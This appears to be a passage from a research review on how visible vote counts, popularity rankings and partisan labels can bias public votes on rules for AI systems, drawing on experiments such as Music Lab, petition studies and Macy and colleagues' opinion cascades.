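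*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on political questions. The team tested whether people accept a decision more readily when they can see who disagreed with them and why. Political scientists call the acceptance of an unwelcome result "losers' consent". The team recruited 181 people in the US, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and asked them to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

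Everyone voted on a proposal before seeing other people's views. About half then saw a chart of figures, each representing a person an AI had interviewed. A figure's position showed how strongly a language model predicted that person would support the proposal, and a dashed line marked the average. Participants had to open three profiles, chosen to cover low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their own experiences. Finally, everyone was told whether the proposal had passed. The researchers arranged for the result to go against each participant's vote, and selected the figures on the chart so that the average would match that result.

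People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 76th percentile. Their understanding of how the decision came about was 0.77 standard deviations higher. They were also more willing to abide by the decision and felt more strongly that their input mattered, but those effects were smaller and less certain.

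The AI had interviewed about half of the participants a week earlier, and the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, much less than it did for the others. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them. If that is right, a display would probably help less when participants have put a lot of effort into the vote, for instance by writing rules of their own.

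Some people who saw no chart suspected that the vote was rigged, and one said that a percentage would have made the result more believable. The suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had fixed every result. One person who saw the chart also wondered whether the percentages were real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording. So a good display can make people trust a rigged result. A convener who wants that trust to be justified also has to publish the votes so that outsiders can check the totals.

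The chart had no significant effect on measured support for the policies, although people who saw it were somewhat more likely to say that their views had shifted. The design makes it hard to conclude from this that showing people a majority against them is harmless. Supporters of a proposal saw a majority against it and opponents saw a majority in favour, so if both groups had moved towards the majority they saw, their shifts could have cancelled out and left average support unchanged. The estimate is also imprecise, at 0.10 standard deviations with a 90% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.28, and a change near the top of that range could be enough to alter which rules make the list.

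The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the numbers, because participants saw predicted support, biographies and recordings together, and spent an average of six minutes listening to other people's voices. In follow-up interviews, one participant reconsidered a preference for local hiring after hearing a healthcare worker describe staff shortages, which looks like informed opinion. Another, who had seen no chart, began to question their own position just because the majority disagreed, which looks more like herding.

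### From news comments to AI rules

Searches of research papers have found no randomised test of visible counts in a vote on AI rules, though one may exist. Everyone in the 2023 public vote saw the same voting screen, so even if it had displayed counts, there would be no comparison group. Any estimate of the effect has to come from other settings.

The 32% figure can't be applied directly, because the median statement in 2023 had about 84% agreement, and raising that by 32% gives 111%. A rough alternative is to apply the increase to the odds. On a site where few readers vote on any given comment, a 32% rise in the probability of an upvote is nearly the same as a 32% rise in the odds. Odds of 84 to 16 are 5.25 to 1, and raising them by 32% gives 6.93 to 1, or about 87% agreement. As in the earlier worked example, a gain of three points in both opinion groups would put the statement above the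 2023 cut-off.

That illustrates how little it would take, but it is not a forecast. Part of the 32% came from people who would otherwise have ignored the comment. In a Polis vote, everyone who sees a statement has to respond before moving on, even if only to pass, so that part of the effect mostly disappears. On the other hand, the 32% was the effect of a single vote, while a running count might show that forty people out of fifty agree.

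Other differences could also make herding either stronger or weaker. A news site's users choose what to read and often know one another by reputation. People recruited by a survey company usually work for pay and don't know the other participants. With no reputation to protect, they have less reason to seek approval, but they have more reason to save effort. Many of the questions will be new to them, which probably makes a majority more persuasive. Yet the 2023 instructions also said that the rules would be used to "directly instruct" a chatbot, and some people may take more care when they believe their vote will have consequences.

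The finding that users correct false downvotes is the least likely to carry over to votes on AI rules. Reddit discourages users from downvoting anything that isn't spam, off-topic or otherwise improper, and on sites with a similar custom, a downvote on a harmless comment looks unfair. A "disagree" vote on a proposed rule is an opinion, so other voters have little reason to cancel it out. Until someone tests this, conveners who show a running count should expect early disagreement to attract more.

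### Never, after each vote, or at the close

Showing the count before people vote is hard to justify if the convener wants independent opinion, and early counts are also unreliable. If 84% of all participants would agree with a statement when voting alone, there is still an 18% chance that no more than three of the first five voters agree, which would make support look like 60% or less. Hiding each count until a statement has fifty or a hundred votes would remove most of this noise, but it would not stop later voters from following an accurate majority.

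Never showing the counts protects the votes completely from this kind of influence, but participants cannot see how the result came about and outsiders cannot check it. The people in the 2026 experiment who saw only the outcome made this complaint. Keeping the counts secret after voting closes also adds no protection, because there are no votes left to influence.

Showing people the count for each statement after they have voted on it is more attractive. Their vote on that statement stays independent if they can't change it later, and they learn something straight away. Fulay and colleagues used this order, showing the chart and the result after each vote and before the next proposal. But their three proposals were on quite separate subjects, while a list of several hundred AI rules contains many that overlap. Someone who learns that 90% of participants want the AI to be respectful already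 knows roughly how those participants will vote on a rule against rudeness. Early voters can also pass the figures on to people who haven't voted yet, and an organised group can watch the totals to see where a few more votes would make the difference.

Showing the count only after voting closes avoids these problems and probably keeps most of the benefit. In the 2026 experiment, the gains in trust came from people who had already voted, so it gives no reason to show anything sooner. The main difficulty is that participants in an online vote may leave after twenty minutes, and someone who voted on the first day has to come back, or open an email, to see the result. Telling people at the start when they will see the full results takes almost no effort and might reduce suspicion in the meantime, though nobody seems to have tested that.

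For a vote meant to record independent opinion, the best choice on present evidence is to hide the counts until voting closes, then publish them in full with the anonymized individual votes and some of the reasons people gave on each side. Several participants in the 2026 experiment wanted to vote again after hearing from others. A convener can allow that in a second round, with the first-round totals on display, as long as the two sets of votes stay separate. If support for a rule jumps between rounds, the convener will know that the jump came after people saw the count, although the reasons published with the count may have caused it.

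## Ranking proposals by popularity

Hiding the vote counts achieves little if the site still sorts proposals by them. A participant who opens a list of several hundred proposed rules can guess that the one at the top is popular, and will probably read it even if they don't finish the list. Polis avoids this by showing one statement at a time. But a convener who collects ideas on a suggestion board, or publishes a list of favourites while voting is open, still shows participants which proposals are popular, even without the vote counts.

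### How two equally liked proposals end up far apart

Mathematicians illustrate cumulative advantage with a model called Pólya's urn. Suppose proposals A and B start with one vote each. Each new voter backs A with a probability equal to A's current share of the votes, and otherwise backs B.

The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If A gets that vote, it has two of the three votes, so the next newcomer backs A with probability 2/3. Both newcomers therefore back A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Both back B with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for a split. All three totals are equally likely, and this stays true as more people vote. Any particular sequence of *n* votes in which *k* go to A has probability *k*!(*n*−*k*)!/(*n*+1)!, so multiplying by the number of such sequences gives

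$$P(k \text{ of } n \text{ new votes go to A})=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\times\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After 100 newcomers have voted, proposal A is as likely to have gained 3 votes as 50 or 97. In the long run, its share of the vote is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so half of all runs end with one proposal above 75%. If the 100 newcomers had chosen by coin toss instead, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a million.

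The vote share also stabilizes as votes accumulate, because the thousandth vote can move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A convener would see a large, steady lead and could not tell that another run could have put a different proposal ahead.

Real voters copy one another less faithfully than this. Suppose four in five choose in proportion to the current shares and the fifth tosses a coin. The shares then drift back towards one half, but the number of votes must grow 32-fold for the expected lead to halve. A proposal with 70% of the first 20 votes would still have about 64% on average after 139 votes, roughly the number each statement drew in the 2023 public vote.

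The urn model fits a site where people pick a few proposals and ignore the rest. Participants in a Polis vote can agree with both A and B, so there the model describes their attention better than their approval.

### The Music Lab experiments

Testing whether people behave anything like the urn requires running the same vote several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On Music Lab, a website they built, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

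The software assigned each visitor at random to an independent arm or to one of eight "influence worlds" of about 700 participants each. Everyone saw the names of the bands and songs, but only those in an influence world saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and developed separately, which makes this a parallel-worlds experiment.

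The team ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person, so a popular song had a high download count beside it but no better position. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top in the influence worlds and a random order in the independent arm.

The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. It measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. The figures below combine those in Salganik and Watts's *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009) with those in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues.

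| Layout | Download counts | Inequality (Gini) | Average difference in a song's share between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Grid, random order | Shown | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.8 points |
| Column, random order | Hidden | About 0.2 | 0.4 points |
| Column, most popular first | Shown | 0.45 to 0.56 | 1.3 points |

With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is more than half the average. Still, the songs that did best in the independent arm rarely did badly in these worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

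Ranking seems to have strengthened the effect of the counts considerably. In the grid, people had about a 20% chance of listening to the currently most popular song. In the ranked column, they had almost a 50% chance, and only about a 5% chance of listening to a song in the middle. However, the team tested the layouts in successive runs instead of assigning people to them at random, and the proportion of women rose from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second. Unpredictability increased by about 50% between the runs, but this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison between hidden and visible counts within each run is stronger evidence because the team assigned people to those conditions at random.

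In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, false popularity became real over time for most songs. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded less music overall than when the ranking was accurate. If proposals behave like songs, a fake ranking could promote a mediocre rule more easily than bury an outstanding one. Most of the rules in the 2023 vote were closer to the mediocre case, in that little separated them.

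### Early signatures on petitions

Petitions are the closest well-studied case to public support for a rule because signing one, unlike downloading a song, commits a person to a view about how other people should live.

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave early help to randomly chosen people and projects on four live websites: Kickstarter, where people fund projects; Epinions, a review site; Wikipedia; and Change.org, which hosts petitions (Healy, 2014, *success breeds success up to a point*). Early help generally led to more success later, but with diminishing returns. According to the University College London press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), doubling the funding did not double the success, and help had much more effect on those who started with very little. A new proposal starts with no votes, so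 early votes from a handful of friends might give it most of the benefit of a large campaign.

The petition result was the least certain. The team added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions, chosen from 200 recent ones. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 more signatures, a third more than the average of 1.74 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

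Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 petitions of their own on Change.org, asking the governments of the 50 US states to reduce inequality through various taxes. Sixty students and staff who supported all the petitions agreed to sign, so the team could start each one with 5, 23, 41 or 59 genuine signatures. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so any effect had to come from the number itself and not from more prominent placement on the site.

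One person signed 321 of the 400 petitions, and van de Rijt and colleagues reasonably doubted that such enthusiasts judged each petition separately. Among people who signed only one petition, the average number of new signatures rose with the starting number, from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. At that rate, about 150 initial signatures bring in one more. The researchers conclude that visible signature counts probably play a minor role in whether a petition succeeds.

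That conclusion may be too reassuring. The petitions starting with 59 signatures gained, on average, only a third of a signature more than those starting with 5, but that was 72% more. Hardly anyone signed any of these petitions, so the absolute effect could not have been large. A visible count would make little difference to a popular petition if it adds a fixed number of signatures, but it could make a big difference if it multiplies the number of people willing to sign. The experiment can't show which is true because none of its petitions was popular. But when the team included the repeat signers, the increase was only 9% and not statistically significant.

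The UK government's petition site offers a much larger, though not randomised, test. The site had always shown signature counts and sorted petitions by popularity by default. In March 2012 it also began to display the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour on its homepage. In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) compared the months before and after this change, using signature counts they had recorded hourly for every petition since the site opened.

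The site's developers had expected the trending list to bring in more signatures without affecting which petitions people signed. The total did not rise, but signatures became more concentrated, with the weekly Gini coefficient increasing from 0.85 to 0.92. The number of petitions that passed 100,000 signatures, the threshold for a parliamentary debate, rose from 3 to 14. If a convener puts rules above a cut-off into an AI constitution, a trending list could similarly change which rules get in, even if nobody new takes part.

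Other things were changing too. The site was less than a year old, its novelty was wearing off, and people were submitting fewer new petitions. Hale and colleagues also estimate that if the list had led every homepage visitor to sign one of the top few petitions, the Gini coefficient would have risen by about 0.06. It actually rose by 0.07. They take the near match as evidence that the list influenced almost everyone who saw it. But the rise slightly exceeded the theoretical maximum, which may just as well mean that something else contributed, especially as the visitor figures come from a later period.

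### Being seen first and being seen as popular

More people read a proposal at the top of a popularity ranking, and those who read it can tell that others like it. A convener can remove the first advantage by shuffling the list and the second by hiding the ranking and the counts, so it helps to know how much each contributes to the proposal's support.

A petition's position on the page can strongly affect how many people sign it, even when the position carries no information. On the UK site, petitions in the top trending slot gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour, relative to their own earlier averages, than those in the second slot. Moving from third to second made no detectable difference. The slots were in two columns, and Hale and colleagues suspect that people skimmed down the left-hand one, which held the first, third and fifth petitions. If so, a petition could lose the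 benefit of a higher rank by moving to the right-hand column.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured the two advantages together in the Mechanical Turk experiment mentioned earlier. They showed people 100 science stories and asked them to recommend those that reported important topics. One group saw the stories in random order with no counts. From its votes, the researchers estimated each story's appeal, meaning the probability that someone who notices it recommends it, and each position's visibility, meaning the probability that someone notices a story there. Multiplying the two gives the expected probability of a vote:

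$$P(\text{vote for story } s \text{ at position } p)=r_s\,v_p.$$

A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Hogg and Lerman compared predicted votes with the actual votes of other participants, who also saw how many votes each story already had. Relative to the prediction, stories with the highest counts received about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The corresponding ratios were about 4 for position and 3 for appeal, so they conclude that visible counts matter about half as much as either. The estimate for the highest counts is rough because participants saw such stories only 165 times, compared with 76,110 times for stories with the lowest counts.

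Researchers disagree about whether counts also change people's judgement of what they have read. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data and argue that they do not. In their model, people first choose a song to try, partly because of its download count, and then decide whether to download it purely on its merits. The model reproduces the inequality and unpredictability of the original experiments well, but this evidence is indirect, since a model in which counts had some effect on judgement might fit equally well. They also argue that a song's chance of being tried was unrelated to its chance of being downloaded afterwards, but this relies on data from the independent arm, where nobody saw any counts.

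Hogg and Lerman found the opposite among people who opened a story and read it in full. These readers recommended half of the stories they opened when counts were hidden and 66% when counts were shown. Most individual stories were also recommended at a higher rate with counts, and those with above-average counts gained the most, so people choosing better stories to open probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

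By contrast, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, later found that neither a story's position nor its visible popularity significantly changed the proportion of its readers who recommended it. However, each of their 1,621 participants read one of ten stories shown in one of ten positions, which leaves about 16 people for each combination. They could easily have missed an effect of the size that Hogg and Lerman reported.

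Which remedy is enough for a vote on AI rules depends on whether popularity affects only what people read or also how they judge it. If it affects only what they read, a convener can safely show the counts as long as every statement gets enough readers, because everyone who sees a Polis statement has to respond to it. But the news-site experiment with false upvotes also pointed to changed judgement, which equal exposure won't prevent, so a convener should not rely on exposure alone.

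### When ranking helps good proposals surface

Few people will read a thousand proposals, so a list that puts the promising ones first saves them from reading the rest. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, people who saw vote counts spent about 20% less time on the task, and the final votes matched the stories' appeal about as well as they did without counts, but the votes were more unequal between stories.

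Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) point out in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* that private first impressions may not identify the best material. This is a deeper objection to the Music Lab approach, which treats popularity in the independent arm as the standard and any departure from it as distortion. The researchers therefore looked for a case where they could measure quality separately from votes, and chose teaching.

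The researchers recruited people online for two short courses, one on programming and one on art. Some participants wrote explanations of the answers to practice questions. Others, in groups of 25, voted for the explanations they thought were good. Some groups saw earlier votes, with the most popular explanations at the top, while another saw the explanations in random order without any votes. Finally, about 100 new people per condition studied the two winning explanations for each question and took a test.

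People who studied explanations chosen by visible, ranked voting reported learning more than those who studied explanations chosen independently. They also scored slightly higher on tests on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professors who graded the explanations without knowing about the experiment rated the two sets about equally, slightly preferring the independently chosen set.

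The result is encouraging for ranking but fragile, because only one group of 25 voted independently for each course, while three groups voted with ranking. If the independent group happened to pick two confusing explanations, all hundred people who studied them would have learned less, and testing more learners would not reveal the problem. The experiment also changed the counts and the order together, so it cannot show which helped.

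*How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that popularity rankings are useful only if good options become popular early, which may not happen in a vote on AI rules. It is more likely when people share a standard for judging the options, as they largely do for a clear explanation of a programming loop. Voters who disagree about liberty and the common good have no such standard, so a ranking will favour whichever side arrives first.

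Some voters also have to vote against the ranking. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can overtake a more popular one if enough people choose it anyway, since each of them gives later voters a reason to do the same. The urn model in which one voter in five chooses independently suggests this could be slow. The better option might catch up on a national petition site with millions of visitors, but probably not when a statement receives 139 votes.

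Another difficulty is that ranking methods designed to find the best item are less suited to choosing many. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* belongs to a line of theoretical work on ranking methods that use social influence to push the best product to the top. Under some of those methods, the market ends in a monopoly for that product. This is useful for finding a hit song, but a convener who needs 75 rules has to know how the fortieth-best compares with the ninetieth, and concentrating attention on the winner makes that comparison harder.

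### Changing the order of the list

Abeliuk and colleagues compared several remedies. They showed volunteers ten science stories, and each person could recommend the one they had read. Some saw the stories in random order, and others saw the most recommended first. For the rest, the software ranked stories by estimated quality, which is the number of recommendations divided by the number of people who opened the story, so that a story got no credit just for having more readers. Each version ran in four separate groups of about 100 people.

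| Order | Popularity shown | Top story's share of recommendations | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random for each person | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Ranking by popularity produced a different winner in each world, and in two worlds the winner was the first story anyone had recommended. When stories were ranked by quality and their popularity was still shown, only two stories won across the four worlds. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that social influence need not make outcomes unpredictable, and that the ranking rule matters more.

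The quality-ranked worlds agreed partly because the software pooled data from all 16 worlds to estimate quality more accurately, so at any moment they all showed their stories in the same order. They would have tended to agree even if that order had been wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a real vote happens only once, so there are no other worlds to pool data from. Different winners across worlds are also weaker evidence of herding than they seem, because the four random-order worlds had four different leaders too, though by much smaller margins.

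Group-aware consensus already resembles a quality ranking, since it uses the proportion of voters who agree rather than the number. But if visible popularity changes people's answers, the proportion becomes biased, and dividing by the number of readers doesn't correct this.

Random order is the simplest remedy and the only one that needs no estimate of quality. People still pay most attention to the top of the list, but the proposal there varies from person to person, so the advantage evens out. The drawback is that bad proposals get as many readers as good ones. This is a serious problem on an open suggestion board full of spam, but a minor one after moderators have cut the list to 275 proposals.

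Equal minimum exposure means that no proposal can lose visibility until a set number of people have judged it. None of these experiments tested it directly, but a third run of Music Lab provides some indirect evidence. Its participants, who were older and came from a different source, listened to about twice as many songs as those in the previous ranked run (7.2 against 3.5 in the influence worlds), and the results seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that wider listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, but they could not be sure because the run had only two influence worlds and different participants.

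Guaranteeing each of 275 statements a minimum of 50 votes would take 13,750 votes, or 36% of all those cast in 2023, and a minimum of 100 would take 72%. If 85% of the public would agree with a statement, the share among 50 random voters would still typically be off by about five percentage points, and in 2023 only about one point separated the median statement from the cut-off. A minimum of 50 could therefore be used to safely remove rules that most people dislike, but would not be enough to rank those near the cut-off.

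Delayed ranking keeps the list in random order until a certain number of people have voted. Nobody seems to have tested this in parallel worlds either, but the urn gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose *m* people choose independently between two equally liked proposals, and everyone after them follows the current shares. The standard deviation of the final share is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(m+1)}}.$$

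With 20 independent voters this is about 15 percentage points, and with 100 it is 7, compared with 29 in the original urn. A delay therefore removes most of the luck but not all of it, since the figure would be 1.6 if 1,000 people all chose independently. A delay also doesn't help a proposal that someone submits after the ranking appears, unless the software gives that proposal its own period of random display.

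If moderators have already shortened the list, the safest choice is to show proposals in random order and hide vote counts until voting closes. Setting a minimum number of votes per proposal is also worthwhile. If there are too many proposals for this, the convener could start with a random order, drop each proposal that most people have rejected once it reaches the minimum, and keep shuffling the rest. This saves participants' time without showing them which of the remaining proposals is ahead.

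## Telling voters which group agrees

A convener who shuffles the proposals and hides the vote counts may still want participants to see who supports each one. A label such as "Democrats are more likely to agree" contains no numbers and doesn't show whether a rule is popular, but a voter can still learn from it which answer is usual on her own side, and that may be enough to change her vote.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) suspected that party lines on new issues can form by accident. In what they call an opinion cascade, a few early people take a position, others in their party follow, and the position comes to look like a matter of principle. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* reports two experiments, with 4,581 participants in total, that tested this idea by adapting the parallel-worlds method of Music Lab to political opinions.

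### Ten worlds and 20 unfamiliar issues

The first experiment was a survey about issues that might become controversial. The team recruited 2,271 people in the US, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and asked them which party they identified with and how strongly. The software randomly assigned them to ten worlds of about 227 people each and showed them up to 20 statements in random order.

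In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. The text was blue for the Democrats, red for the Republicans, and purple if the two were level. Each answer could change the colour that the next person saw. In the other two worlds, which served as the independent arm, the text was always purple and participants learned nothing about one another.

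Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people already had a partisan opinion, for the same reason that Music Lab had used unknown bands. The issues named in their article include robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Klaas (2024), in *Can chaos theory explain polarization?*, gives three examples of questions without a party line, probably from the same list: whether self-driving cars should minimise deaths even if that means sacrificing the passenger, whether AI should search email servers for blackmail, and whether to allow gene editing against invasive species. If so, at least three of the 20 issues (robot lawyers, self-driving cars and AI email searches) concerned AI or automation, and all three would suit a public vote on AI rules.

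In the independent arm, 51% of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, which is about what chance would produce. In the worlds with labels, 62% matched.

The team also measured the partisan gap on each issue, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap was 10 percentage points without labels and 29 with them. Among everyone else, it was 8 and 21. These figures fit the previous result, because if 62% of each party take their own party's side, the gap is 62 − 38 = 24 points. The measure ignores which party agreed more, so chance differences between small groups add to the average even when the parties don't really disagree. The figures therefore probably understate the change.

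No issue divided the parties significantly in either of the independent worlds, but six did in one of the worlds with labels. Most Democrats there supported the statements on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty and opposed those on great books, obedience and gas engines, while most Republicans did the reverse. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another, although a commentator who saw only one world could probably have explained why Democratic support for robot lawyers was natural for liberals.

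Those reversals are weaker evidence than they sound. If Democrats and Republicans think alike about an issue, the party that comes out slightly ahead will vary by chance. The size of the differences is more convincing. On average, the partisan gap on an issue differed by 28 points between two worlds with labels, while sampling error alone would produce a difference of about 7 points in groups of this size. The article reports only 0.6 points for the independent arm, which looks too low for so few people.

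### The first ten voters

Macy and colleagues then tested what best predicted the final gap on an issue in each world. The final gap had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among the first ten people to answer in that world, but only 0.18 with the gap in the independent arm, which reflects how much the issue appeals to each party when nobody sees a label. The first ten answers therefore seem to have mattered far more than the parties' initial views.

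The contrast is probably smaller. The team reports a correlation of 0.43 with the independent arm elsewhere in the article. Since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, the smaller number is probably the share of the variation that the independent arm explains, which is not comparable with 0.67, a correlation. On the same scale, the first ten people explain 45% of the variation and the independent arm explains 18%. Part of the 45% also reflects the issue itself rather than luck, because the first ten people were responding to it too.

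The second experiment turned the survey into a game. Its 2,310 participants each saw 15 of the 20 statements and competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each one in a separate survey. Those in the worlds with labels saw the label, chose an explanation for it (ideology, history or popularity), made their prediction and then gave their own opinion. The team expected the prize and the extra attention to make people follow the label more closely, but people followed it less closely.

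| What the final gap is compared with | Correlation in the survey | Correlation in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among the first ten people | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gap in the independent arm | 0.43, or 0.18 as first reported | 0.69 |

In the game, 38% of predictions went against the label, and people's own opinions tended to follow their predictions. Macy and colleagues suggest that having to explain the label drew people's attention away from it and towards the issue. If they are right, a convener could weaken a label's influence by making people think about each rule before they vote. But the game also added a prize, a prediction and a delay, and the team did not randomly assign people to the survey or the game, so it is hard to know which change mattered.

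### How the design affects the estimate

To strengthen social influence, the team began the survey question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" and coloured the answer buttons to remind people of the parties. Everyone, including the independent arm, saw the same wording, so the wording alone cannot explain why people with labels conformed more. But it probably made them more receptive to the label, which would make the estimate too high for a vote that never mentions parties. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* should help show how much such reminders matter. It is designed to prompt some of its 600 to 800 participants to think about their economic or cultural identity before they evaluate AI.

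Choosing unfamiliar issues also raises the estimate, since people with no opinion are easier to sway. Such issues seem a fair test for a rule about robot lawyers, but they are a poor one for a rule that AI should be respectful, which most people can judge without help from their party. The median statement in the 2023 public vote had such broad support that a label would rarely have turned a majority against it, but even a small shift in support could have put it on the list.

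The effect of leaving out the numbers is harder to assess. If 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans agree with a statement, it appears in blue, just as it would at 90% and 10%. A voter who knew that the blue text was based on two or three people would probably ignore it, so hiding the numbers makes early labels more persuasive. Later, hiding the size of a large, real majority may make the labels less persuasive.

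The effect on the unpredictability of the outcome is clearer. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song raised its count a little, which helped the next listener to find it, but in Macy's survey, a Republican who agreed with a "Democratic" statement usually did not change the colour that marked it as Democratic. Macy's team chose this design to prevent the drift that a reanalysis had found in Music Lab, where the separate groups of listeners moved back towards the result of independent choices. Neither of the team's experiments showed such drift. The results therefore show how long an early accident can last when the display hides its size. Early accidents should be easier to correct when the display gives percentages.

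Other features of the experiment lower the estimate. Participants could not talk to one another, and no politician, journalist or campaign took up the issues. Outside the laboratory, such discussion and attention can reinforce a party line once it has formed.

### How partisan opinion on AI already is

Macy and colleagues conclude that outcomes become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal. How much a label could sway a vote on AI rules therefore depends on whether people already have opinions about AI and whether those opinions follow party lines.

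Recent US surveys show large party differences on some questions and almost none on others. The 2025 figures below come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The May 2026 figures come from a Fox News poll (2026), and the June and July figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
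|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 33% |
| Give priority to protecting the public interest | May 2026 | 83% | 77% |
| Coordinate with other countries | May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
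| Oppose new data centres in their area | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% |

The parties differ most, by 22 points, over whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, and almost as much over who should be in charge. The difference in trust reverses when the question is about the EU instead of the US, which suggests that people were partly giving their view of the institution. The wording of a proposed rule that mentions a government or an international body may therefore lead voters to associate it with a party, whatever the convener displays.

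Opinion can also change quickly without dividing the parties further. Opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026, which were about four months apart.

Most of these questions concern government policy, while an AI constitution concerns how a model should behave. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) is closer to the second topic. It surveyed people in Germany and the US about four ways of moderating AI systems, including for safety and to reduce bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than others to favour all four. The researchers consider this consistent with people taking cues from their parties' leaders, but it is equally consistent with people choosing a party that shares their values. A survey taken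 at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Evidence also suggests that people have their own reasons for their views on regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people who considered AI riskier and more consequential gave more support to safety-focused regulation. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that, in surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities of both parties favoured a federal agency to regulate AI. An accidental early lead is less likely to overturn opinions like these than opinions about licensed jurors.

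### Whether party cues change opinions about AI

Party leaders have not given voters consistent guidance. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) points out that President Trump issued an order favouring the AI industry although Congress had almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Most Republicans still said in mid-2026 that the government had done too little. The president had evidently not persuaded them, though it is unknown how many would have held that view if he had taken the opposite position.

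Experiments on other subjects suggest that the effect of cues depends on how researchers present them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes one in which people moved towards their party's position only when the researchers portrayed the parties as polarised. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. If voters respond to AI rules the same way, a label showing that the other side likes a rule could reduce votes for it even if their own side has no position.

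The closest randomised evidence on AI is still Macy's experiment, which included robot lawyers among its issues. Its cues came from ordinary party members, and it is unclear whether cues from party leaders would have more or less effect.

Cues may become more common as AI becomes an ordinary political subject. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 US states and studied debates over AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. Legislators from both parties could often cooperate in those years, partly because neither party had an established position on AI. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on. The evidence concerns legislators, but it suggests that a rule about AI in policing would become associated with a party sooner than a rule about medicine doses.

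### Showing opinion groups on a map

Polis doesn't normally label statements by party, but its optional map of the opinion groups reveals more than Macy's label in one way. A voter can see what her group thinks about many statements at once and how far it is from the other groups.

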